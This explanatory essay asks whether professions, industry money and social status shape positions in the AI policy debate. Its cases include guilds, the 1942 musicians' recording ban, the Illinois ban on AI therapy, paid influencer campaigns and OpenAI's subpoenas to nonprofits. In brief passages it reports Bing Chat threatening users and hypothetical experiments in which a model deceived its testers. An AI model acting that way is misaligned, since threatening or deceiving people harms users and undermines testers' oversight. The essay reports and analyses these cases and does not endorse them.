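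Their model has a ruler, citizens who pay tax, and a supply of possible replacements. The ruler first decides whether to let in a new technology, which costs nothing and raises output. The cost to the citizens of replacing him is then set at random. It can be negative, for instance if he is so incompetent that the country would be better off without him. The citizens keep him or replace him, and whoever ends up in power collects the tax. A new ruler always adopts the technology.

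In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens remove a ruler who has adopted a new technology only if the change of ruler itself would benefit them. If he has refused the technology, they will accept some loss from replacing him, as long as it is smaller than their gain from the technology under his successor, so refusing gives them more reason to remove him. But adopting can also threaten his position, because a new technology may enrich merchants who can finance a rival, or gather workers in cities where they can revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that this upheaval makes a ruler easier to replace on average.

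The decision comes down to one inequality. Let α be the factor by which the technology multiplies output. Let µ be the average cost of replacing the ruler once he has adopted it, as a share of output, and γµ the average cost if he keeps it out. His chance of staying in power is ½ + µ if he adopts and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he refuses, where any result above 1 counts as 1. He adopts the technology if

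α × (½ + µ) ≥ ½ + γµ − (α − 1).

The left side is his chance of survival multiplied by the larger tax base, and the right side is his chance of survival with the old tax base. Suppose γ is 2.5 and the technology raises output by 10%, so α is 1.1.

| Ruler's security (µ) | Survival if he adopts | Value of adopting | Survival if he refuses | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | 0.40 | Adopts |
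| Moderate (0.2) | 70% | 0.77 | 90% | 0.90 | Refuses |
| Full (0.5) | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler with no security adopts the technology because citizens are likely to throw him out if he doesn't. A fully secure ruler adopts it because nothing can dislodge him and he can tax a richer country. A moderately secure ruler refuses because adopting it would raise his revenue by 10% but cut his chance of staying in power from 90% to 70%. With these numbers, he refuses whenever µ is between about 0.11 and 0.41.

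Blocking also becomes more likely when the ruler has other income that depends on holding office, such as rents from feudal land, and less likely when a more advanced neighbour might invade. Acemoglu and Robinson think landed elites in Britain, and later in Germany, felt secure enough to accept industrialisation, while those in Russia and Austria-Hungary did not. They call this interpretation "speculative" and say it needs proper statistical tests.

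This model gives only limited support to the charge that professions block AI to protect themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that powerful groups block change because they fear losing power rather than income, since a group that keeps its power can use it to claim a share of the gains. British landowners supported industrialisation even though it hurt the value of their land. If the same reasoning applies to professions, one that is sure of its bargaining power should ask for money and let the technology in. It should try to stop the technology mainly when that power is at risk, for example when AI threatens a licensing board's authority over who may practise. The comparison is loose, since doctors and lawyers do not govern and have to persuade a legislature to act for them.

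### Guilds and the musicians' ban

Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, gives an account that fits professions better. Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, points out that customers in a market can support a new product by buying it but can't stop other people from buying it. Those who expect to lose from it therefore try to move the decision to a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, and much of the fight is about who gets to decide.

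Skilled workers have more reason to resist a new technology than owners of machines do. When steam replaced water power in Lancashire, mill owners took a loss on their old equipment and bought steam engines. A fifty-year-old weaver could not exchange thirty years of practice for a different skill. Investors today can likewise buy shares in an AI company, while translators cannot exchange their experience for another skill.

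The craft guilds of European towns protected such skills by controlling prices, how work was done and who could do it. Fixed prices stopped an inventor from underselling his colleagues, detailed rules about methods stopped him from working in a new way, and long apprenticeships kept out people with fresh ideas. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild of Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a revolutionary way of making bentwood furniture, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. Thonet escaped only because the court made his workshop an "Imperial privileged factory".

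Guilds also trained young craftsmen and protected buyers from shoddy work. Mokyr reports that the historian S. R. Epstein defended them for passing technical knowledge between generations. Mokyr sees no contradiction between this role and the guilds' hostility to new methods, and he accepts that some resistance to technology does society no harm. A rule that only trained cabinetmakers may sell furniture can both protect customers and exclude inventors, so one cannot infer the guild's motive from the rule alone.

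*Innovation and Its Enemies* (Juma, 2016) argues more generally that unacknowledged economic motives often lie behind legitimate worries about morals, health or safety. In an interview for The Conversation's *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, Juma, who taught at the Harvard Kennedy School, gave the example of American laws on the taxing, labelling and sale of margarine, which he said were intended to block it. Margarine's main opponent was the dairy lobby. Juma thought people resist losing income, identity, a worldview or power, and do not resist things merely because they are new or out of ignorance. TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences, noted in an article on the book that some of these fears prove correct, and mentioned asbestos and cigarettes.

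Juma's cases also include American musicians, who fought recorded sound. In the 1920s about 22,000 of them accompanied silent films, according to 99% Invisible's *One Year*, an audio documentary. Films with recorded sound arrived in 1927 and eliminated most of this work. Chicago had employed about 2,000 accompanists, but by the mid-1930s only 125 cinema jobs remained there. Then jukeboxes replaced bands in bars, and radio stations played records because they were cheaper than hiring musicians. James Petrillo, who became president of the American Federation of Musicians in 1940, complained that musicians, unlike miners, had made "the machine that might destroy them". By June 1942 more than half of the union's 138,000 members had no work.

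On 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped making records. Petrillo said the ban was permanent and refused to name terms, partly because unions had promised not to strike during the war and a list of demands would have made the ban look like a strike. The ban cost most members little, since few earned a living from recording. In a Gallup poll, 75% disapproved of it, and a cartoonist drew Petrillo riding a dinosaur. The record companies released songs they had stockpiled in July, and later recorded singers with choirs instead of bands.

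After six months, Petrillo demanded a royalty on every record, to be paid into a fund that would hire unemployed musicians to give free concerts. The three companies that dominated the market rejected the idea as socialistic, but Decca, the smallest of them, had nearly run out of unreleased songs and gave in that September. It agreed to pay 2.5% of its sales, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which still runs the concerts and wrote its account for its own anniversary. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944, by which time Petrillo had turned down a personal appeal from President Roosevelt.

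The royalties came to $4.5 million by 1947. Congress had passed a law to weaken the union, and a second law made the fund illegal in its original form. The musicians had to stop recording again in 1948 to save the fund. The American Federation of Musicians says it became the largest single employer of live musicians in the world, but the free concerts it paid for could not replace the jobs in cinemas and bars.

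Petrillo said that nobody was "big enough in this country to stop progress". He had demanded a complete stop and settled for a share of the money, which is roughly what Acemoglu and Robinson would expect from a group that still has bargaining power. A profession that calls for a ban on AI might therefore accept a smaller concession. The musicians were also an odd elite, because they had the collective power to silence an industry for two years, but most of them were out of work and the public was against them.

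### What professions have asked for

Professions that feel threatened by AI can defend themselves in different ways. Doctors, lawyers and therapists need a licence to practise, so a legislature can reserve tasks for them. Actors and screenwriters have unions that negotiate with a few large employers. Novelists, illustrators, journalists and academics mostly have to rely on copyright and their influence over public opinion.

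Therapists in Illinois obtained the strongest protection. In August 2025 the state became the first in the country to ban AI therapists. Only licensed humans may now deliver counselling, according to Bob Morgan for Illinois, a state legislator's website, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions. They may use it for scheduling and billing. *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that they may also use it for support tasks, such as analysing anonymised data, if the patient consents. The state department that enforces the law can fine offenders up to $10,000 (IDFPR, 2025).

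The Illinois ban on AI therapy has an openly stated economic motive. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes the law's purpose as protecting patients from unqualified AI products "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's thousands of providers. Kyle Hillman, who handles legislation for the Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers, called the law a win for "both public protection and professional integrity". Morgan's website justifies it by citing cases of harm.

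The design of the law is some evidence of what its supporters wanted. Illinois could have allowed AI products that passed a clinical trial, which would have protected patients without reserving the work for anyone. It instead required a licensed human, much as the Viennese guild had required a registered cabinetmaker. But the law also restricts therapists' own use of AI. A profession interested only in income might have asked for the sole right to use AI, so that each member could see twice as many clients. A critic could reply that guilds restricted their own members too, to stop any of them from outproducing the rest. Legislators in 2025 may also have left out a clinical trial option simply because they doubted that anyone knew how to test an AI therapist.

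Hollywood's unions bargained for control over AI. On 4 June 2026 members of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, approved a four-year contract with studios and streaming services, with 91.42% of votes in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, noted that only about 19% of eligible members had voted. Union leaders say the contract protects actors against synthetic performers made with AI. The studios had wanted a contract longer than the usual three years, and the union agreed after they made the extra year worthwhile. Screenwriters had approved their own four-year deal in April. Later in June the directors ratified one designed to protect jobs during a "historic slump", according to Ray (2026), in *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal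 Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*. Because the industry was shrinking anyway, a union would have wanted to protect jobs even without AI.

In the copyright dispute, writers and artists complain that AI companies trained models on their work without permission. If this is theft, they could demand a ban on the practice or a fee for it. Kumar, Themelis and two colleagues at a philosophy and psychology laboratory at Boston University argued in a 2026 essay that creators may deserve licensing fees but have no good case for banning the training. Authors are in much the same position as Petrillo's musicians, because their own work is also being used to compete with them, and many who call for a ban might accept a royalty.

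These demands have little to do with AI safety advocacy. Neither the Illinois law nor the actors' contract limits how powerful a model anyone may train, and a rule against AI therapists would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Professional self-protection may explain part of the wider opposition to AI, but it is a poor explanation for why someone would campaign for a treaty on the most advanced models and not for limits on chatbots that write advertisements.

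### Opposition to AI as a mark of status

Writers, academics and journalists have few licences or union contracts to defend, but they strongly influence what educated people think. Mokyr's earlier article *Technological Inertia in Economic History* lists two separate sources of resistance to technology: people whose assets it threatens and intellectuals who oppose it on principle. Many intellectuals belong to both groups in the case of AI.

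Kumar and colleagues argue that the knowledge and verbal skill which "cultural elites have been monopolizing" may soon be cheap, and that this threatens the elites' income and standing. In their account, anxious people want arguments against AI, and other writers supply them in return for attention. The view then spreads to people whose own work is safe. In their social circles, opposing AI shows "moral seriousness and solidarity", and anyone who disagrees can expect to be attacked. A person can gain further respect by repeating the criticism more loudly. This explanation combines motivated reasoning with conformity and doesn't require anyone to lie. Kumar and colleagues also concede that it is often rational to adopt what well-informed friends believe.

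The essay's best evidence is that some critics seem to have changed their principles. Intellectuals used to defend file sharing, fan fiction and sampling in hip-hop, and treated companies that insisted on strict copyright as villains. Now many of them want strict copyright enforced against AI. The essay also claims that people took up the environmental case against data centres only after coming to dislike AI for other reasons. By its figures, heavy chatbot use causes about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions a year, compared with 14 tonnes for the average American.

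Both patterns have innocent explanations. Someone who sides with individuals against large companies would have defended the fan-fiction writer against Disney and would defend the novelist against OpenAI now, on the same principle. Worry about data centres may have grown because companies began building many more of them. Kumar and colleagues themselves take the projected growth in electricity use more seriously than the present level.

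The natural test would be to compare people whose work AI threatens with similar people whose work is safe, but the essay does not do this. It observes that some scientists are enthusiastic about AI while humanities professors struggle to see it as anything but a tool for plagiarism. That fits the argument about status, but AI may also be more useful in the sciences, and professors who have had to mark machine-written essays have had a bad experience of it whatever their status. Social pressure also pushes some people to favor AI. A venture capital partner who told colleagues that AI was overrated would probably suffer for it too, and the essay says that the heads of AI companies have come to believe their own hype.

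Several of the four authors are professors, so they are criticising a view that would protect their own profession. This makes them somewhat more credible, although contrarian essays also attract attention. A grant funded by the John Templeton Foundation supported the work. The four take care to avoid the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from, and spend most of the essay on the actual arguments against AI.

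### Replies on behalf of people with something to lose

Kumar and colleagues repeat a joke by Paul Bloom that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers knew things about Uber that its passengers did not, such as what a driver has left after paying for fuel and repairs, but they were bad judges of whether passengers would like it. The same is often true of people with a stake in AI. A therapist knows better than most people what can go wrong when someone in crisis gets careless advice, and we should take that testimony seriously. But the therapist may be a poor judge of whether a chatbot is better than nothing for someone who can't afford therapy.

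A second reply is that people are entitled to defend their livelihoods. Economists sometimes say that a technology is worth having if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but Mokyr observes that the winners rarely pay, because it is hard to identify the losers and measure what they lost. If a copy-editor's trade disappears, the people who now pay less for editing will not compensate her, and politics is one of the few places where she can ask for something in return. Few people object when farmers vote on farm policy with their farms in mind. Juma's remedy was to share the benefits of new technology more widely, and the record royalty was an attempt to do that.

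This reply defends the motive but not every rule that results from it. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie thinks medieval guilds lasted because they spread the cost of their privileges over many outsiders, who found it hard to resist. A review of her work in Harvard Business Review named the American Medical Association as a modern counterpart. Someone in Illinois who wants to talk to an AI therapist is one of those outsiders, and she has no association to lobby for her. The musicians' demand for payment at least leaves the public with the technology.

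Finally, AI companies and their investors are also becoming established institutions with something to protect. Juma noted that the fossil fuel industry began to resist renewable energy as solar power became cheap. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the innovation a ruler blocks can be a new law or institution that would benefit everyone else, as well as a machine. Suppose legislators propose to let inspectors halt the training of a dangerous model. A company with a large but insecure lead resembles the moderately secure ruler, because it might lose its position under the law even if society became better off. We should expect its owners to resist such a law for the same reason that therapists resist chatbots, and with far more money.

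## The case that critics of AI safety speak for the AI industry

Safety advocates say that AI companies and their investors already fight such laws, often through people who seem to be speaking only for themselves. Critics had accused safety advocates of running a bought campaign, and Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accused the critics of the same. He described the attacks on safety advocates after Jacob Coxon's resignation as "a concerted messaging campaign" pushed by figures close to the industry. He also conceded that safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

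The charge can be true even if the industry has never paid most critics. Companies could spend money to find people who already doubt the danger and give their views a much larger audience, so that legislators hear more doubt than they otherwise would. Advocates who make this charge usually say this has happened before.

### The tobacco and oil precedent

The cigarette manufacturers who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953 needed only to keep open the question of whether smoking was safe, because legislators tend to wait while experts appear to disagree. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". The companies paid for research, publicised whatever cast doubt on the harm, and asked for firmer evidence before anyone acted.

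In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell call this the "Deny and Delay Playbook". They say, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, that industries used it again in the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Casper and Hadfield-Menell work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. All three want governments to do more about AI, so they are not neutral in this debate.

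They ask readers to guess the origin of three quotations with the subject blacked out. In the first, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In the second, Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, wrote in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the third, Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote in a 2024 letter about a California AI bill that the risks might justify its precautions, "but current evidence suggests otherwise".

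The three do sound alike, but an honest person who thought the evidence was thin would use the same words. The case against the tobacco companies became overwhelming when lawsuits uncovered internal documents showing that they knew more about the harm than they admitted. Nobody has published comparable documents from AI investors. The precedent also fits the leading AI laboratories badly, because their chief executives tell the public that their product could be catastrophic. The precedent fits investors and chipmakers better, because they mostly say the danger is exaggerated.

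Another difference from the tobacco case is that doctors in 1965 could count smokers with lung cancer, while nobody can count past catastrophes caused by advanced AI, so a request for evidence is not necessarily a pretext. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. They also point out that a record of success can mislead engineers, as nine successful launches did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

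They propose starting with rules that make companies produce evidence. How critics respond to such rules is a fairly good way to tell sincere doubt from the kind tobacco companies spread. Someone who wants more evidence should welcome a duty to report what goes wrong with a model, unless they can explain why it would cost too much or reveal too little. A critic who demands proof but opposes every rule that might produce it is acting much more like the tobacco companies.

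### Industry money in AI research

AI companies already employ or fund much of their field, whereas tobacco companies had to seek out friendly scientists. At NeurIPS 2023, one of the largest AI research conferences, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of accepted papers.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla asked readers to imagine 10,000 health policy researchers at a conference on the effects of smoking, with tobacco companies paying for the event and for many of the speakers. They thought AI research was in a similar position. According to Casper and colleagues, Abdalla and Abdalla found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one.

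"At some point" includes both a professor who won a small prize ten years ago and one whose laboratory would close without Google. And if nearly everyone in a field has a tie to industry, the tie cannot explain why some of them fear advanced AI and others dismiss that fear. It could still affect what the whole field chooses to study. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to performance far outnumbered ethical principles and user rights. That is what one would expect if companies set the agenda, but engineers without corporate money might also care most about making things work.

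In the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 17 researchers argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before making "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had industry affiliations that they did not disclose in the article. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies, including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs, that new AI rules might affect. In October 2024 the 17 added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but they did not say what these were.

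Readers of a political argument should know about such jobs, and the article should have listed them rather than relying on the note. But we can infer little from the omission about why the five held their view. Casper and colleagues reported no ties for the other 12 co-authors, who signed the same article. The 17 also called for a registry, model testing and incident reporting. An industry seeking only delay would probably not have asked for these measures, although the 17 gave regulators no specific role in them.

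### Who attacked AI safety in September 2026

In his study of the backlash, Johnston tried to show who was behind the criticism at a particular moment. He founded and directs the Midas Project, the watchdog that publishes Model Republic, and is an interested party himself. The Midas Project says it accepts no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or from their leaders. Johnston wrote on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek grants, that it had started with less than $25,000 and some volunteers, and that he was then its only full-time employee. Neither statement identifies the donors. The rule would also allow donations from someone who only owns shares in an AI company, and some of the largest safety donors have owned such shares.

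With the help of AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X through keyword searches. He identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time, but each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

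Johnston attributes much of this activity to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. They included Andreessen Horowitz, the "All-In" podcast, the super PAC network Leading the Future, and Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks. Dark money groups can spend on politics without naming their donors. Alliance for the Future, another political group, also keeps its donors secret and opposes regulation.

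The study is good evidence that many people with money in AI joined the attack, but weaker evidence that they caused it. Keyword searches for attacks like these will find people who write in slogans and miss a computer scientist who explains at length why she doubts that a language model could escape human control. Johnston also picked the accounts because they were promoting the attacks. Even if most of the loudest few dozen have industry ties, we know little about the many others who posted something similar once or twice.

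The larger problem is that Johnston collected posts from only one side. Suppose 30 of 50 loud critics of AI safety have ties to the industry. That would be much less damning if 35 of 50 loud defenders worked for groups that safety donors support. People who post about policy all day are often paid to do so, whatever their opinion. The safety side also has professional campaigners. By Gage's figures, super PACs that favour limits on AI spent $44.4 million on the midterms, while industry-backed ones spent $27.9 million.

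The timing also fits more than one explanation. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote. Both a coordinated campaign and thousands of irritated people who had never spoken to each other would have responded straight after such an event. Signs of coordination, such as shared wording or records of payment, would help distinguish the two.

Some months earlier, Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, had found suspicious similarities in posts attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The posts came from more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale. The similar phrasing suggests that they were working from the same text, but it doesn't show who wrote that text or whether anyone was paid to use it.

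### How Model Republic inferred payment from links

A second investigation came much closer to showing that people were paid. In November 2026 Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. He based this on the links in their posts and had no invoices or bank records.

These links usually sent readers through an address at mycreator.studio before the article, with a code for the influencer and the campaign. Readers would hardly notice, but whoever ran that address could count how many people each influencer had sent.

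Dowdell then had to show who ran it. In 2022, WIRED identified a web domain used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers. Links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the newer links also led to web addresses containing the tag "urban_legend", and any newer link that named another source of traffic also named Urban Legend.

Posts with the tracked links were very probably paid, though most carried no label. Under the firm's terms, which Dowdell found in an archived copy of its software from December 2023, creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning that they earn money when a reader clicks, signs up or donates. An influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to Urban Legend.

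Some of the promoted articles also looked paid for. The website Trending Politics filed four of its five articles in these campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China. Urban Legend created its first link to that article within two and a half hours of publication.

This is the best evidence of payment in the whole dispute, but it doesn't establish who the client was. The links show that Urban Legend probably paid the influencers, and someone must have paid Urban Legend, which declined to comment. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. The evidence for a connection to Innovation Council Action is weaker. It is partly that some campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy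 adviser, but a different client could have liked those articles.

The content also makes it hard to treat the AI industry as having one message. The most common themes were attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI for being "woke" and support for the Trump administration's position on China and chips. OpenAI's president helps to fund the network behind Build American AI, but other campaigns in the same collection attacked OpenAI. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad, while a laboratory that fears Chinese competitors may want those sales restricted. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or favoured safety. Urban Legend evidently accepts clients with conflicting views. Most of the more than 8,000 tracked posts that Dowdell found were not about AI.

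In another Model Republic investigation that month, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, Johnston traced thousands of posts praising Nvidia and opposing export controls to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia stood to benefit from the posts, but that alone does not show that it ordered them.

### An offer from Build American AI

Taylor Lorenz, who reported WIRED's investigation, learned of the $5,000 TikTok deals because SM4, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, tried to recruit her, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. An SM4 staff member told her the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans.

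The brief included sample scripts, one of which ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" *The Influence Machine*, a critical commentary on the campaign, adds that the organisers wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, especially women who post about family and daily life. Their viewers might have distrusted the same words from a Republican operative or a venture capitalist, and would not have learned who was paying.

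Lorenz's report names the agency and its client, so it supplies the step missing from the Urban Legend case. However, a script about China isn't an argument that advanced AI is safe, since someone could fear both Chinese AI and a loss of human control. The link to AI safety comes from other statements by Build American AI. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told the New York Post that people who push "AI doomerism" would make America fall behind. Pixel Envy pointed out that the Post quoted him without telling readers who funds the group.

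Hidden payment is also common in American politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that one campaign in California's primary had paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each. In Kentucky, a network of influencers promoted a Republican Senate candidate, and none acknowledged payment. Safety groups hire video makers too. So the discovery that somebody paid for posts against AI regulation does not set the AI industry apart from other campaigners, but it does mean viewers should not take the posts for spontaneous opinion.

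Leading the Future's associates may have done more than hire people. *The Influence Machine* describes another of Johnston's investigations, into a website called The Wire by Acutus. The site had published 94 articles without naming an editor or owner. Detection software rated 69% of them as entirely machine-written, though such software makes mistakes and the figure is rough. More than a third read like paid advocacy. More seriously, the site sent interview requests under false names, including one to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the safety group Encode. Johnston traced the site to political consulting firms connected with Leading the Future's network.

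### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Calvin had already faced a much more forceful inquiry. In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to try to find out who was paying its critics. Elon Musk, a co-founder of the company, was suing over its move towards becoming a for-profit business. OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It suggested that they had some connection to Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

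The Midas Project and Johnston each received a 15-page subpoena from OpenAI. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that the company wanted to know about all of the Midas Project's funding, including when each donor had given and how much. OpenAI asked Encode for documents on any part Musk had played in founding that group. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit, according to a newspaper report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*.

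OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and wanted to know whether the backers owned shares in its competitors. That is a fair question, since two major safety donors had invested in Anthropic and Musk runs a rival AI company. Johnston asks a similar question about the industry's defenders. But Johnston can only follow links and ask for comment, while OpenAI could go to court if a group with one full-time employee refused to answer.

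Some of OpenAI's evidence was weak. It suspected that CANI, another critical group, was connected to Musk because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners turned out to be an elderly couple, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never taken money from Musk or spoken to him, as Futurism reported.

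OpenAI has produced no public evidence that Musk secretly funded the Midas Project or Encode. That counts somewhat in the groups' favour, because a company with good lawyers and a strong motive looked for it. It does not clear them completely, since they objected to the breadth of the demands and a court case does not necessarily make every donor's name public. Encode shared some of Musk's legal position and said so openly in its brief, but two parties can oppose the same restructuring without one paying the other.

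The courts did not settle the matter either. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had stopped OpenAI from seeking more documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and about any involvement by Meta, but that ruling concerned a different suspected alliance. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), but the case was about Musk's complaint against OpenAI, not the nonprofits' donors.

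The subpoenas most clearly affected the people who received them. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Calvin's home, and Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. OpenAI described the subpoenas as a routine step in litigation. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but publicly warned against tactics that would make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", as The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported.

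### Critics whom industry money cannot explain

Johnston's own results partly support the critics. Some of the most frequent posters in the backlash had no known tie to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". Others, such as Jim Stewartson, came from the left and dismissed fear of AI as industry hype. It would be odd for an AI company to pay for that message, which implies that its product is less powerful than it claims. Evidence of hidden payments could still emerge, but a theory that treats the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment cannot be disproved, so nobody should accept it from either side.

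Many of the objections also predate the campaign, so it cannot have originated them. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. A year earlier, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because there is no past data to check them against. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed California's AI safety bill in 2024.

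This reply answers the claim that the recent campaign invented the doubts. It is weaker against the complaint about research, since companies were funding computer scientists long before 2025. It also doesn't help every early critic. When Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should wait until they understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems, his firm already had a financial stake in the answer. Casper and colleagues quote all of these people as part of a movement for "evidence-based" policy, but warn against treating them as a single group.

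Paying someone to spread an argument does not make it false, and rejecting it on that ground alone would be the genetic fallacy. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. One can test that claim by checking what companies have stopped publishing and who can still afford to compete, and a list of the magazine's donors would add little.

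The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which appeared a day earlier, attacks METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its objections include that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half of its money from the US government. Even if both points are true, they are almost no evidence about whether METR's evaluations are any good. The argument would be just as weak if the foundation had written the article for free.

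Payment matters when counting how many people agree. If a few clients paid for the posts Dowdell traced, the 80 influencers are no more independent of one another than employees hired for their views.

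## How to tell whether an interest has shaped a belief

People on every side of the AI debate stand to gain if their view prevails, and some have taken money to spread it. Critics often treat this as enough reason to dismiss what they say. It can be enough when a claim rests only on the speaker's word, but not when the speaker offers an argument that others can check.

Suppose Martin, the investor who writes that fear of AI is overblown, publishes a calculation of what a licensing law would cost small companies. His shares in AI firms are a good reason to check the calculation carefully, but they are not one of its premises. An arithmetic error would be the same error if someone without shares had made it. Someone who rejects the calculation because Martin owns shares commits the genetic fallacy.

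Most readers can't check a technical claim about a language model, so they rely on the word of someone who should know. Motive matters much more in these cases than when readers can check the claim themselves, because a person's word is evidence only if they would probably have said something else had the facts been different. If their interests would have led them to make the claim either way, the fact that they made it is no evidence that it's true.

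An interest can also affect what a speaker leaves out of an argument. If Clara's nonprofit describes three experiments in which a model deceived its testers and omits thirty in which it did not, every statement it makes may still be true and every inference valid. A reader who knows about her interest at least knows what kind of omitted evidence to look for.

### What a warning is worth

A listener can use odds to work out how a motive affects the weight of an expert's testimony. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9, and an expert then warns that it is. The listener divides the probability that the expert would give this warning if the system were dangerous by the probability that the expert would give it if the system were safe. The result is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds.

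An expert with nothing at stake might warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. That expert's warning multiplies a listener's odds by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 31%. An expert who earns a living from warnings might give one 95% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it isn't, so the warning raises the estimate from 10% to only 12%. An expert who would lose a job by speaking might warn 50% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, so the warning raises the estimate from 10% to 53%.

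| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Gains by warning | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% | 6% |

With these invented numbers, a warning from an expert who gains by warning still raises the estimate slightly. A warning would count against the danger only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger, and a salary alone would rarely have that effect. So "she is paid to say it" is a reason to leave one's estimate roughly unchanged, not to believe the opposite. Silence from someone who usually profits by warning is also quite informative. If Clara's nonprofit examined a new model and raised no alarm, that should reassure people about as much as silence from an expert with no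 stake.

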